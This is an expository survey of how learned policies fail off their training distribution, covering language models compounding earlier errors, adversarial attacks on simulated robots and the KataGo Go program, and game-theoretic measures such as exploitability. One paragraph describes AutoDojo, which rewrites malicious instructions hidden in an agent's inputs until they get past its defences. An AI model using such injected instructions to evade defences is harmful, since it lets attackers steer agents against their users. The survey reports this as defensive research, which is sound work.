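Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models continue the text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes most likely continues with another mistake. If so, the models err because the earlier mistakes are evidence that more will follow, not because the state is unfamiliar. Similarly, an opponent who blunders once is probably prone to blunders, but here the evidence is about the model itself. A better predictor would pick up on that evidence more readily, which may be why making the models larger doesn't help.

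Reasoning did help in this task. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, so they may have succeeded by ignoring them. Removing the earlier turns from the record also helped models that don't reason, but asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

A model can't ignore a mistake as easily when its task is to improve on it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models hard problems along with one or two wrong solutions, which the models had to check before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, a single wrong solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%. Two Nemotron models with 7 and 32 billion parameters lost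 about 14 and 16 points, so size made little difference there either. GPT-5 went from 89% to 88%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. These two lost about 6 and 4 points on the 2025 problems, but that set has only 13 problems, so small differences don't mean much.

So using larger models doesn't remove the effect. Reasoning seems to remove it when the model can start afresh, and otherwise to leave much of it in weaker models but little in the strongest ones. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of answers to an arithmetic puzzle and found that attempts made after seeing a wrong solution were closer to it than attempts made without it. The wrong solutions mostly came from other models, so this differs slightly from testing how models handle their own errors. But when GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers,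 its accuracy also declined, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent attempts improved.

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) uses a setup closer to a relay race. It inserts misleading reasoning partway through a model's own correct reasoning and tests whether the model recovers. It reports that aggressively filtering the training data can make this ability vary widely from one stage of training to the next.

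An agent that uses software tools may act differently depending on how its failed calls are recorded. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models became more likely to make a tool call after seeing the same call fail. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call's text, whatever the outcome. Replacing that text with a description of the error removed 76% of the effect, and the models no longer repeated the exact call when they always chose the most likely next token. A developer can therefore sometimes get an agent out of a bad state by rewriting the record, which isn't possible for a robot that is already off balance.

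Agents on realistic tasks recover from many of their mistakes unaided. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks, usually within a few steps, and from 32.8% in web tasks. In the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. Both models are old now, so current ones may well do better.

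After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types. Some types may be easier to fix, but a record that contains a corrected mistake may also be a better guide than one full of uncorrected mistakes. Recovery helped little unless it was complete. Agents finished 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

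## Does training on discovered failures protect against an opponent?

Unlike Lan and colleagues, an opponent would pick states to make the robots fall. People who hold the coverage view hope that developers can use an artificial opponent to search for states that the policy handles badly, train the policy in those states, and repeat until the search finds nothing more. People who favour explicit requirements doubt that this can give worst-case safety, because any list of repaired failures is finite and the next opponent can look for a failure that isn't on it.

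Experiments so far mostly suggest that training on discovered failures does not protect a policy against an opponent that can adapt. The training usually stops the known attack, but researchers who then trained new opponents against the repaired policy could usually beat it again, though this sometimes took much more effort.

### How an opponent makes a rare state common

A flaw in one state lowers a policy's average performance by the probability of reaching that state multiplied by the loss there. An opponent can change that probability. Suppose a game-playing program loses whenever it reaches a certain position, which comes up in one ordinary game in a million. The flaw lowers the program's ordinary win rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points, so training gets almost no signal to remove it. An opponent who can bring about the position in nine games out of ten wins at least that often.

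Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, showed that finding such states can be an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They call the policy under attack the *victim* and the opponent that learns to beat it the *adversary*. If the victim's policy $\pi_v$ stays fixed, its moves are simply part of the adversary's environment:

$$T_\alpha(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{b}\pi_v(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

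$T$ gives the probability of the next state $s'$ when the adversary takes action $a$ and the victim takes action $b$. $T_\alpha$ gives the probability of $s'$ when the adversary takes action $a$ and the victim's policy is held fixed. The adversary can then learn by trial and error without seeing inside the victim's network. It can only do what the rules of the game allow, unlike the worst case in a robust Markov decision process. Assuming a fixed victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally test a policy and then freeze it.

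### Winning without standing up

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots trained by *self-play*, which here means playing against older versions of their opponents. In one game, a humanoid runner has to cross a line and a humanoid blocker has to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while an adversarial blocker won 86% after less than 3% as much training as the runner. The adversarial blocker lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched.

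To test whether the adversary won through what the runner saw, the researchers replaced the opponent's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then won 99% of games against the adversary but did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of games. Seeing the opponent helps the runner in normal play, but it also gives an adversary a way to control the runner's inputs.

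Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of these games, even though the runner had not trained against anything like them. The extrapolation view can therefore be right about most unfamiliar states and still not help against an opponent that searches for the exceptions. Kang and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers, whose outputs usually drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar, but not when the inputs are adversarial.

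Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the first originally had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, because the new adversary had to interfere physically instead of confusing its victim. Retraining also made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker. A runner retrained only against the adversary could no longer play well against the ordinary blocker, and one retrained against both lost to the ordinary blocker in 57% of games, up from 48%.

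### A ring of stones

The robots were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from a general lack of skill. Go programs are a harder test. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. The usual measure of search is *visits* per move, roughly the number of positions the program examines.

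In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against frozen copies of KataGo, using KataGo's own network to predict its replies. When KataGo played without search, the first adversary tricked it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then hard-coded a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. With the rule in place, the same adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

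Wang and colleagues repeated the attack with the rule in place and produced a different adversary, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a level they judge to be well above the best human players. Amateurs can beat the adversary, so its wins against KataGo don't come from general skill at Go.

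People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several other Go programs in the same way.

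### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the updated networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two other defences. The first was repeated adversarial training, with nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. For the second, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods, and this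 might make it bad at recognising a ring that spans half the board.

The table gives the results of new attacks on each defence. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 network | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
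| Hand-built positions, December 2023 network | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
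| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 network had trained on positions from the two attacks that beat its predecessor, yet a third attack beat it. After nine rounds of adversarial training, KataGo could beat all eight earlier adversaries it had trained against. But the separately trained adversary won most games against it at 512 visits, with less than 5% as much training computation as KataGo had used. The transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never trained against that network.

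### Why the repairs don't spread

Covering every kind of state that matters is hard in Go, because networks seem to group states differently from people. Tseng and colleagues note that people find the various ring attacks similar and equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn them almost separately.

KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, explains that fights over rings vary in the size of the ring, the safety of the stones inside it, the number of empty points next to each group, and much else, so the number of combinations is enormous. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but they come up often in self-play. Rings are rare, and skill in ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them well enough. Training on rings can also overcorrect. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a participant who charted KataGo's retraining reported that the network for a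 time "over-learned" that rings die and misjudged many that should have lived.

The "gift" attack has a different cause. KataGo gives away two stones in a shape where it could normally capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. According to the developer, this rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and the network's estimates for the gift positions are the same under each version of the rule. As the extrapolation view predicts, the network has extended the usual pattern to rare positions where it doesn't hold, and the adversary exploits those positions.

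The rule against early passing worked much better than any of this training. It applies in every position, and Wang and colleagues confirmed that their second adversary won no games with the passing trick. This result is good evidence for the requirement view in cases where someone can write the requirement down, but nobody has a similarly simple rule for which rings are safe.

Work on language-model agents suggests the same conclusion. *AutoDojo* (2026) automatically rewrites malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads until they get past the agent's defences. If a developer retrains a detector on these attacks, the program can search again for ones that the new detector misses. The strongest defences in the paper's tests instead restricted where the inputs to an agent's tools could come from.

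Tseng and colleagues still think that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely, because learning to resist any fixed attack takes little computation. When they alternated between finding attacks and training against them, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so faster attack methods would allow many more rounds. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a driving policy and its adversary together as a zero-sum game, and proves that an idealised version reaches a Nash equilibrium. But idealised forms of self-play also converge to equilibrium, and the ring attack shows that KataGo's actual self-play had not.

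### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

Newer architectures may reduce the weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this lowered the ring attack's chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, the test used an old adversary, and KataGo's earlier defences also did well until researchers trained a new adversary.

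KataGo moved to transformers in the summer of 2026, and its developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient. Their public log of updates, which runs to September 2026, includes no test on rings. Given how Tseng and colleagues' transformer fared, the switch alone is no reason to expect that the weakness is gone, although the new networks are much stronger and have had years of training on ring positions. It is not yet known whether a new adversary could beat them.

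A match in July 2026 shows roughly how strong KataGo is in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes Shin as saying that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin won the deciding game by concentrating on territory and avoiding fights, so the match provides little evidence about rings. Still, Shin played with two extra stones, whereas Pelrine had been able to give an earlier version nine.

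### Partners who sabotage the game

An adversary in Go can hurt its victim only by winning, but in a cooperative task it can more easily do so by ruining the task for both sides. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this *self-sabotage*. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with two earlier methods stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner could not finish a dish. The partner learns nothing useful from this, because no policy would do well against it.

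Suppose two delivery robots, a victim and an adversary, meet in a corridor. Each earns 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they choose differently. The adversary can also park across the corridor, in which case each earns −1. An adversary that only wants to minimise the victim's reward will park. Lauffer and colleagues would instead require the adversary's policy $\pi_a$ to be a best response to at least one policy that a partner might have:

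$$\min_{\pi_a} U_v(\pi_v,\pi_a)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \pi_a\in \mathrm{BR}(\pi')\ \text{for some }\pi'.$$

$U_v$ is the victim's expected return and $\mathrm{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'$. Whatever the victim does, the adversary earns −1 by parking and at least 0 by keeping left or right, so parking is never a best response and the condition rules it out. If the victim always keeps left, the worst partner still allowed is one that keeps right, because keeping right is a best response to a partner who also keeps right. The victim can protect itself by choosing each side half the time, earning 0.5 on average with any partner that doesn't park.

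Checking this condition directly is impractical for neural networks, so *rational policy gradient* gives the adversary a separate training partner, called a manipulator:

1. The adversary learns to earn as much as possible for itself when it plays with the manipulator, which keeps its behaviour sensible.
2. The manipulator adjusts its own play so that what the adversary learns next will work badly with the victim.
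3. After training, the developer discards the manipulator and pairs the adversary with the victim.

The adversary also practises a little with the victim during training. Otherwise the pair might do badly only because the adversary itself was in unfamiliar states.

In Overcooked, this method found an adversary that reduced a self-play agent's score from 240 to 4.6. The self-play agent always relied on the two cooks moving around each other clockwise, and the adversary went anticlockwise, so they blocked each other. This is a real weakness, since a human player might also go anticlockwise.

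Training against sensible adversaries can also help with new ones. In a small game about collecting coins of matching colours, where partners could not see each other, the victim earned a reward of 0 after ordinary adversarial training. After training with rational policy gradient, it earned 0.72 against one kind of new, sensible adversary, compared with 0.16 for an agent trained by self-play. Against a second kind, it earned 0.88, compared with 0.96 for the self-play agent. The game is far simpler than Go, though, and the method deliberately leaves out people who would block a robotaxi even if doing so left them somewhat worse off.

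### More search, and users without enemies

More search per move makes a Go program harder to beat, but it helped the original KataGo only slowly. The first ring adversary still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Search helped more after the nine rounds of adversarial training, when raising the visits from 512 to 4,096 cut the separate adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%. But 4% is only a lower limit on the program's exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could gain. The last adversary in the series won 42% of its games even at 65,536 visits.

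Tseng and colleagues found that when KataGo used four times as much search, the separate adversary needed slightly more than four times as much computation to learn to beat it, at least up to 1,024 visits. The attacker does this extra training once, while the defender runs the extra search on every move.

Another reply is that many users don't need worst-case safety. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo* reports that professionals, national teams and television commentators use the program for study and analysis. Rings hardly ever occur in the games they study, and nobody gains by steering the program towards one. For them, giving up much ordinary strength to remove the weakness would not be worthwhile, and it was reasonable for KataGo's developers to keep ring positions to a few tenths of a percent of training games. A bot that plays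 strangers for rating points has more need of worst-case safety, because once one person discovers a trick, everyone else can copy it.

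## Can game-theoretic concepts be applied to a network without explicit information sets?

A Go program with zero exploitability would be playing a Nash equilibrium, so no opponent could gain by finding a trick against it. Game theorists define Nash equilibrium for strategies on a game tree, along with stricter concepts that require rational play after every history. A neural network contains only weights that turn its observations into probabilities over actions, with no tree or list of information sets.

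Game-theoretic concepts can be applied in principle, because a network that receives only the player's observations has to treat all the histories in an information set alike. Running it on every possible sequence of observations would produce a complete behaviour strategy, which one could check against any game-theoretic definition. In practice there are usually too many sequences to go through, and training doesn't adjust the network's behaviour for each one separately.

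### No written tree

Checking for subgame perfection requires finding the subgames. This is easy in the entry game, which has only one apart from the game itself. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players can't see each other's marks, is far larger despite having only nine cells. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) counts about 20 billion states and six million information sets in it.

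Nobody can write down the rules of city traffic. A tester can use a simulator to see what follows an action, but can't learn from a million simulated trips which histories are missing from the sample. If no trip contains a car reversing out of a tunnel, the tester can't tell whether this is possible but off-path, or impossible.

### Histories that the network merges

A network may also ignore differences that the player can see. In the game with two sizes of shop, if the incumbent can see the size, it should fight only small shops, because accommodating gives it 1 in either case, while fighting gives −1 against a large shop and 2 against a small one.

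Suppose the network's learned features encode that a shop has opened but not its size, and that 80% of new shops are large. Fighting every shop would earn 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4 on average, so the network learns to accommodate every shop and earns 1. An incumbent that used the size would earn 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Accommodating every shop is therefore optimal for the network's coarser information sets but not for the game's, which distinguish large shops from small ones.

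To judge a network by its own information sets, we would first have to identify them, and their boundaries are rarely clear. If a network fights small shops 12% of the time and large ones 10% of the time, it is unclear whether they belong in one set or two. The sets can also change during training, as they did when agents in the icy maze stopped using the signal. A player that discards information it once had also lacks perfect recall, which Kuhn's theorem and Selten's existence proof both depend on.

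### One set of weights for every choice

Sequential rationality concerns whether a player could do better by changing the choice at one information set while leaving all other choices alone. An experimenter can make such a change by overriding the network's output, but training can't change one choice in isolation because all the choices depend on the same weights.

For example, suppose a network computes its fight logit as a weighted sum of two features, which are (1, 0) in town A and (0.8, 0.6) in town B. Both logits start at zero. Training visits only town A, where fighting is a mistake, and lowers the logit there to −3, which means a 5% chance of fighting. This changes only the first weight, but it also lowers the logit in town B to −2.4 and the chance of fighting there from 50% to 8%. If fighting is right in town B, training has made the network's policy worse there. A table with a separate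 entry for each town would have kept the chance of fighting in town B at 50%.

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) reports this problem in early experiments. Training a network further on one part of a game also changed its play in other parts and made its overall play worse.

### Trembles that nobody chose

Networks usually turn logits $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

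$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}},$$

which never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. Strictly speaking, then, play can reach every history and Bayes' rule always supplies a belief. If such strategies formed an exact Nash equilibrium, they would even be rational at every information set, since a mistake anywhere would lower someone's expected payoff.

Training only gets close to an equilibrium. With a logit of 0 for staying out and −12 for entering, the newcomer enters about six times in a million games, too rarely for the incumbent to unlearn its threat.

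The relative sizes of these probabilities can also determine the right response, as with trembles in the game with two sizes of shop. Suppose the incumbent can't see the size, and the newcomer's logits are 0 for staying out, −12 for a large shop and −10 for a small one. A new shop is then small with probability 88%, and the incumbent should fight. If the last two logits are swapped, the probability falls to 12% and the incumbent should accommodate. The gradient of each logit is proportional to the probability of its action, so training barely changes either logit once both actions are rare, and the difference between them may be left over from the starting weights. If the developer has the finished network always take its most likely action, the trembles disappear.

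*Quantal response equilibrium* fits softmax outputs better because it requires every action to have a positive probability and better actions to be more likely. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with players who also dislike risk. Its main advantage is that small errors in estimated payoffs change play only slightly. If fighting goes from looking 0.01 better than accommodating to looking 0.01 worse, an exact best responder switches from always fighting to never fighting, while a softmax response with a temperature of 0.1 lowers the probability of fighting only from 52.5% to 47.5%. In tests on coordination games, agents trained with the paper's method did about as well as Nash-based ones when playing with their training partners, and substantially better with others.

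A network with a softmax output plays a quantal response only if its logits follow the actual payoffs. Training does little to ensure this in rarely visited states.

### No separate beliefs

Sequential equilibrium requires a probability for each history in an information set, but a policy network returns only probabilities of actions. If a network playing the incumbent fights 90% of new shops without seeing their size, one could infer that it assigns a high probability to a new shop being small. But it might equally be repeating behavior it learned against earlier opponents.

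Programs that need beliefs usually get them from outside the policy network. Kubicek and colleagues train a second network to generate action sequences that could have led to what the player has observed. They have to keep training it as the strategy changes, or the policy would optimise against out-of-date beliefs.

Correct beliefs still don't determine what a player should do. In one of their examples, Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails and Player 1 guesses, earning 1 for matching heads, 2 for matching tails and nothing for a wrong guess. In equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 2/3. If Player 1 correctly believes that Player 2 is doing this, either guess has an expected payoff of 2/3, so always guessing heads is a best response. But if Player 1 does that, Player 2 can switch to tails and leave Player 1 with nothing.

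### What exploitability measures

Exploitability accounts for the opponent's reply. In a two-player zero-sum game, let $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be Player 1's expected payoff. Rudolph and colleagues define the exploitability of a pair of policies as

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')}{2}.$$

Exploitability is what a best-responding opponent earns on average when it plays half the games in each seat. MIT EECS's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* quotes a co-author describing this opponent in poker, who doesn't know the player's hand but knows how the player would act with any hand. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, and choosing evenly among the three moves has 0. Playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an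 opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter.

The calculation needs only the network's action probabilities at the game's information sets. It doesn't matter how the network groups histories internally, how it shares weights, or whether it has beliefs. This removes most of the difficulties above for zero-sum games small enough to enumerate.

Exploitability leaves out play in states that only the policy's own mistakes lead to. Suppose a program opens Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe in the centre in all but one game in a million, and loses every game in which it opens in a corner. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the weakness adds at most 0.000001 to its exploitability, because an opponent can't force it to open in a corner. A best-responding opponent also doesn't make unprofitable mistakes, so failing to punish such mistakes doesn't increase a policy's exploitability, as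 with the bad guess in Guess-the-Ace.

Every Nash equilibrium has zero exploitability, so the measure can't distinguish refined equilibria from the rest. Outside zero-sum games, researchers often add up how much each player could gain by changing strategy alone. For "stay out, fight" this sum is also zero.

In larger games nobody can compute the maximum and minimum in the formula, so researchers train an opponent instead. Any particular opponent $\hat\pi_1$ satisfies

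$$J(\hat\pi_1,\pi_2)\le\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2),$$

so the result is only a lower bound. An opponent that had learned to win 0.1 per game from the rock-heavy player would prove an exploitability of at least 0.1, when the true figure is 0.25. The successive attacks on KataGo show how misleading a low bound can be. Kubíček and colleagues, in their work on equilibrium refinements, scored each method by its worst result against the other methods in two larger games, and they call this a very limited approximation of exploitability.

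### Five games with exact answers

Until recently, researchers mostly computed exact exploitability for very small games. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes it for five much larger games in roughly 30 to 90 seconds each.

| Game | States | Information sets |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million |
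| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million |

In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of the board, and in the dark version they can't see each other's moves. In the abrupt versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn.

They used the software to compare seven ways of training a network, and presented the results at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Three of the seven adapt game-theoretic algorithms:

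- *Fictitious play* repeatedly learns a best response to the average of all earlier policies.
- *Double oracle* learns a best response to an equilibrium of a smaller game, in which each player picks one of the earlier policies.
- *Counterfactual regret minimisation* works out, separately at each information set, how much better each action would have done, and shifts towards the better ones.

Another three are general policy-gradient methods, including PPO. These raise the expected return in small steps, with a bonus for keeping the policy random. The seventh, R-NaD, is a less standard policy-gradient method designed for games.

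For each combination of method and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then ran the best five with ten new seeds each. The first stage took 5,250 runs and the second took 1,750, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

The three general methods did best and were about equal. The regret-based method was uncompetitive in every game. The double-oracle method was also mostly uncompetitive, though some of its runs in Dark Hex found an exact equilibrium. Fictitious play and R-NaD occasionally matched the general methods but usually did worse. Results were similar when the methods played each other directly. In Liar's Dice, PPO averaged 0.09 against fictitious play, 0.32 against the regret-based method and 0.49 against double oracle, where 1 would mean winning every game.

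Part of the explanation may be that the game-theoretic algorithms were designed for tables. Regret minimisation gets its guarantee by treating each information set independently, and a network with shared weights can't do that. Rudolph and colleagues also note that the version they tested collects data by acting uniformly at random, so it has trouble covering the histories that matter.

Abrupt Dark Hex has 27.3 million information sets, and a run of 10 million steps can visit at most 10 million of them. The final strategy therefore relies on extrapolation in at least 63% of the information sets. The general methods still beat the alternatives on a measure that lets the opponent steer play into any of those unvisited sets it can reach.

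Rudolph and colleagues consider the question open because four of the five games are similar, dozens of variants of the game-theoretic methods exist, and preliminary tests suggested that all seven methods would have kept improving with more steps. For now, algorithms built around information sets don't seem to be the best way to train a network to play well at them.

### Building a smaller tree

If the full tree is too big, an analyst can build a rough one. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025), in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, extend the double-oracle idea in this way:

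1. They solve the current small tree.
2. For each player, they train a network in the full simulator to respond as well as possible to that solution.
3. They add the new networks to the tree as extra branches and repeat.

One test game is a negotiation over a set of items, in which each player has private values and a private fallback offer. The analyst represents this game with a smaller tree that includes only the details they decided to keep. A branch in the smaller tree means "negotiate as this network would", not a specific offer. A function assigns each information set of the real game to one in the smaller tree, so the analyst has in effect chosen the information sets.

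If every new network became an option at every turn, the tree would grow exponentially. Ten networks to choose from at each of six turns would give a million paths. Konicki and colleagues therefore add new networks at only some information sets.

Training approached equilibrium faster when the solution to the small tree had to be subgame perfect than when it could be any Nash equilibrium. This is probably because a Nash solution may contain empty threats, and the next network would then learn to respond to an opponent who wouldn't carry them out.

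Subgame perfection here applies only to the choice between networks. If one network makes an absurd counter-offer after an unusual signal, the small tree has no branch that corrects only that offer.

### Solving part of the game during play

Strong poker programs compute a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and then solve the current part again more carefully as they play. They can't assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, because an opponent who hasn't could exploit the new strategy. A *gadget game* addresses this by giving the opponent an imaginary choice between entering the current part of the game and taking a fixed payoff equal to the best they could get there against the blueprint. If the new strategy never makes entering better than the fixed payoff, it is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

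Kubíček and colleagues show that play can be very bad even when this guarantee holds. In their example, Player 2 secretly picks heads or tails. Player 1 then either forfeits and gets −1, or guesses and gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The blueprint forfeits half the time and guesses heads half the time. With this blueprint, Player 1 averages 0 if Player 2 picks heads and −0.5 if Player 2 picks tails, and the gadget game uses these values as its fixed payoffs.

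If Player 1 keeps the blueprint, Player 2 can't do better than the fixed payoffs and may as well take them. Player 1 then never has to choose between guessing and forfeiting, so the blueprint is a Nash equilibrium of the gadget game even though guessing always beats forfeiting. In the real game, Player 1 makes that choice every time.

The remedy is to force Player 2 to enter with a small probability that shrinks to zero. Forfeiting then lowers Player 1's expected payoff, so Player 1 stops doing it. In the real game, Player 1's worst-case payoff rises from −0.5 to at least 0, compared with 0.5 in equilibrium. This forced entry, or tremble, applies only to the imaginary choice, which makes it much easier to compute than trembles on every action.

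In tests on three standard games, the refined solutions never did worse than the unrefined ones and often did better, though these tests used tables rather than networks.

Kubicek and colleagues' test-time method applies the idea to networks. At each decision, the program trains its network further on simulated games that start from positions consistent with what it has observed. A small temporary network makes the opponent's imaginary choice. After each game, the program restores the original weights, which prevents the leakage the researchers had seen earlier.

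In Battleship, a program that did this won more than 80% of its games against one that spent the same extra computing time training from the start of the game. In small games where exploitability could be computed, the method helped weak blueprints a lot, but it made the strongest ones slightly worse in two of the three games.

They also prove a limit on the damage when a penalty of strength η holds the new strategy near the old one. If the old strategy has exploitability ε and the largest payoff is $R$, solving the whole game again gives an exploitability of at most

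$$\varepsilon+R\sqrt{4\varepsilon/\eta}.$$

For ε = 0.01 and $R=\eta=1$, the bound is 0.21, or 21 times ε. When the program solves only part of the game, the bound covers only that part.

Training during play suits off-path states well because the program trains from an unfamiliar state when it reaches one. This requires a simulator that can start from that state and enough time to run it. A Battleship program has both, but a car approaching a dead traffic signal has very little time.

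### Keeping rare moves alive during training

Developers can also change the payoffs in training so that no action dies out. Masaka, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games*, test two such changes. One of them adds

$$\mu\ln\frac{\sigma(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

to the payoff of each action $a$, where $\pi(a)$ is its current probability, $\sigma(a)$ its probability under a fixed anchor strategy, and μ the strength of the change. If the anchor gives an action a probability of 0.5 and the current strategy gives it 0.001, the bonus is 6.2μ.

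In the entry game with an even anchor, the bonus would keep the newcomer entering sometimes even while the incumbent fights 90% of the time. The newcomer's best probability of entry would be 0.03% for μ = 0.1 and 17% for μ = 0.5. At 17%, the incumbent would face entry often enough to unlearn its threat fairly quickly. But the stronger bonus would also distort the final result, because training would settle on an incumbent that still fights 2% of the time and a newcomer that stays out of 13% of games for no good reason. Developers can reduce the distortion by weakening the bonus over time or moving the anchor towards the current strategy.

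In Masaka and colleagues' experiments, both changes gave significantly lower exploitability than the same algorithm without them. The researchers used tables to isolate the effect, so their results don't show what happens when information sets share weights. Rudolph and colleagues' comparison gives some indirect evidence on this, since its three successful methods used a similar bonus for randomness, larger than usual for single-agent tasks.

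### Pricing algorithms, where the states are explicit

Economists have checked off-path play much more directly in pricing algorithms. In simulations from 2020, two sellers each used Q-learning to choose among 15 prices, based only on the two prices from the previous period. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 states, and each algorithm's whole strategy is a table that anyone can read.

The algorithms learned to charge high prices. On average they earned 85% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought over competition. To find out why neither undercut the other, the economists forced one to lower its price for a single period. The other, which was free to respond, lowered its price too, and prices usually returned to their old level in five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases the forced cut lost money overall.

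The researchers could also calculate the best response in every state. In about half of 1,000 runs, both algorithms played best responses to each other in the states they actually visited. Subgame perfection requires best responses in all 225 states, which the algorithms very rarely achieved. The average loss from not playing a best response was only about 0.2% in visited states and 1.8% across all states. Random exploration alone had tried each action in each state about 20 times, which is impossible in a game with millions of information sets.

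Other economists have questioned whether the price war after a price cut is really a punishment. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off price wars, which a test that forced only price cuts would have missed. They also found that the algorithms sometimes settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punished departures from those.

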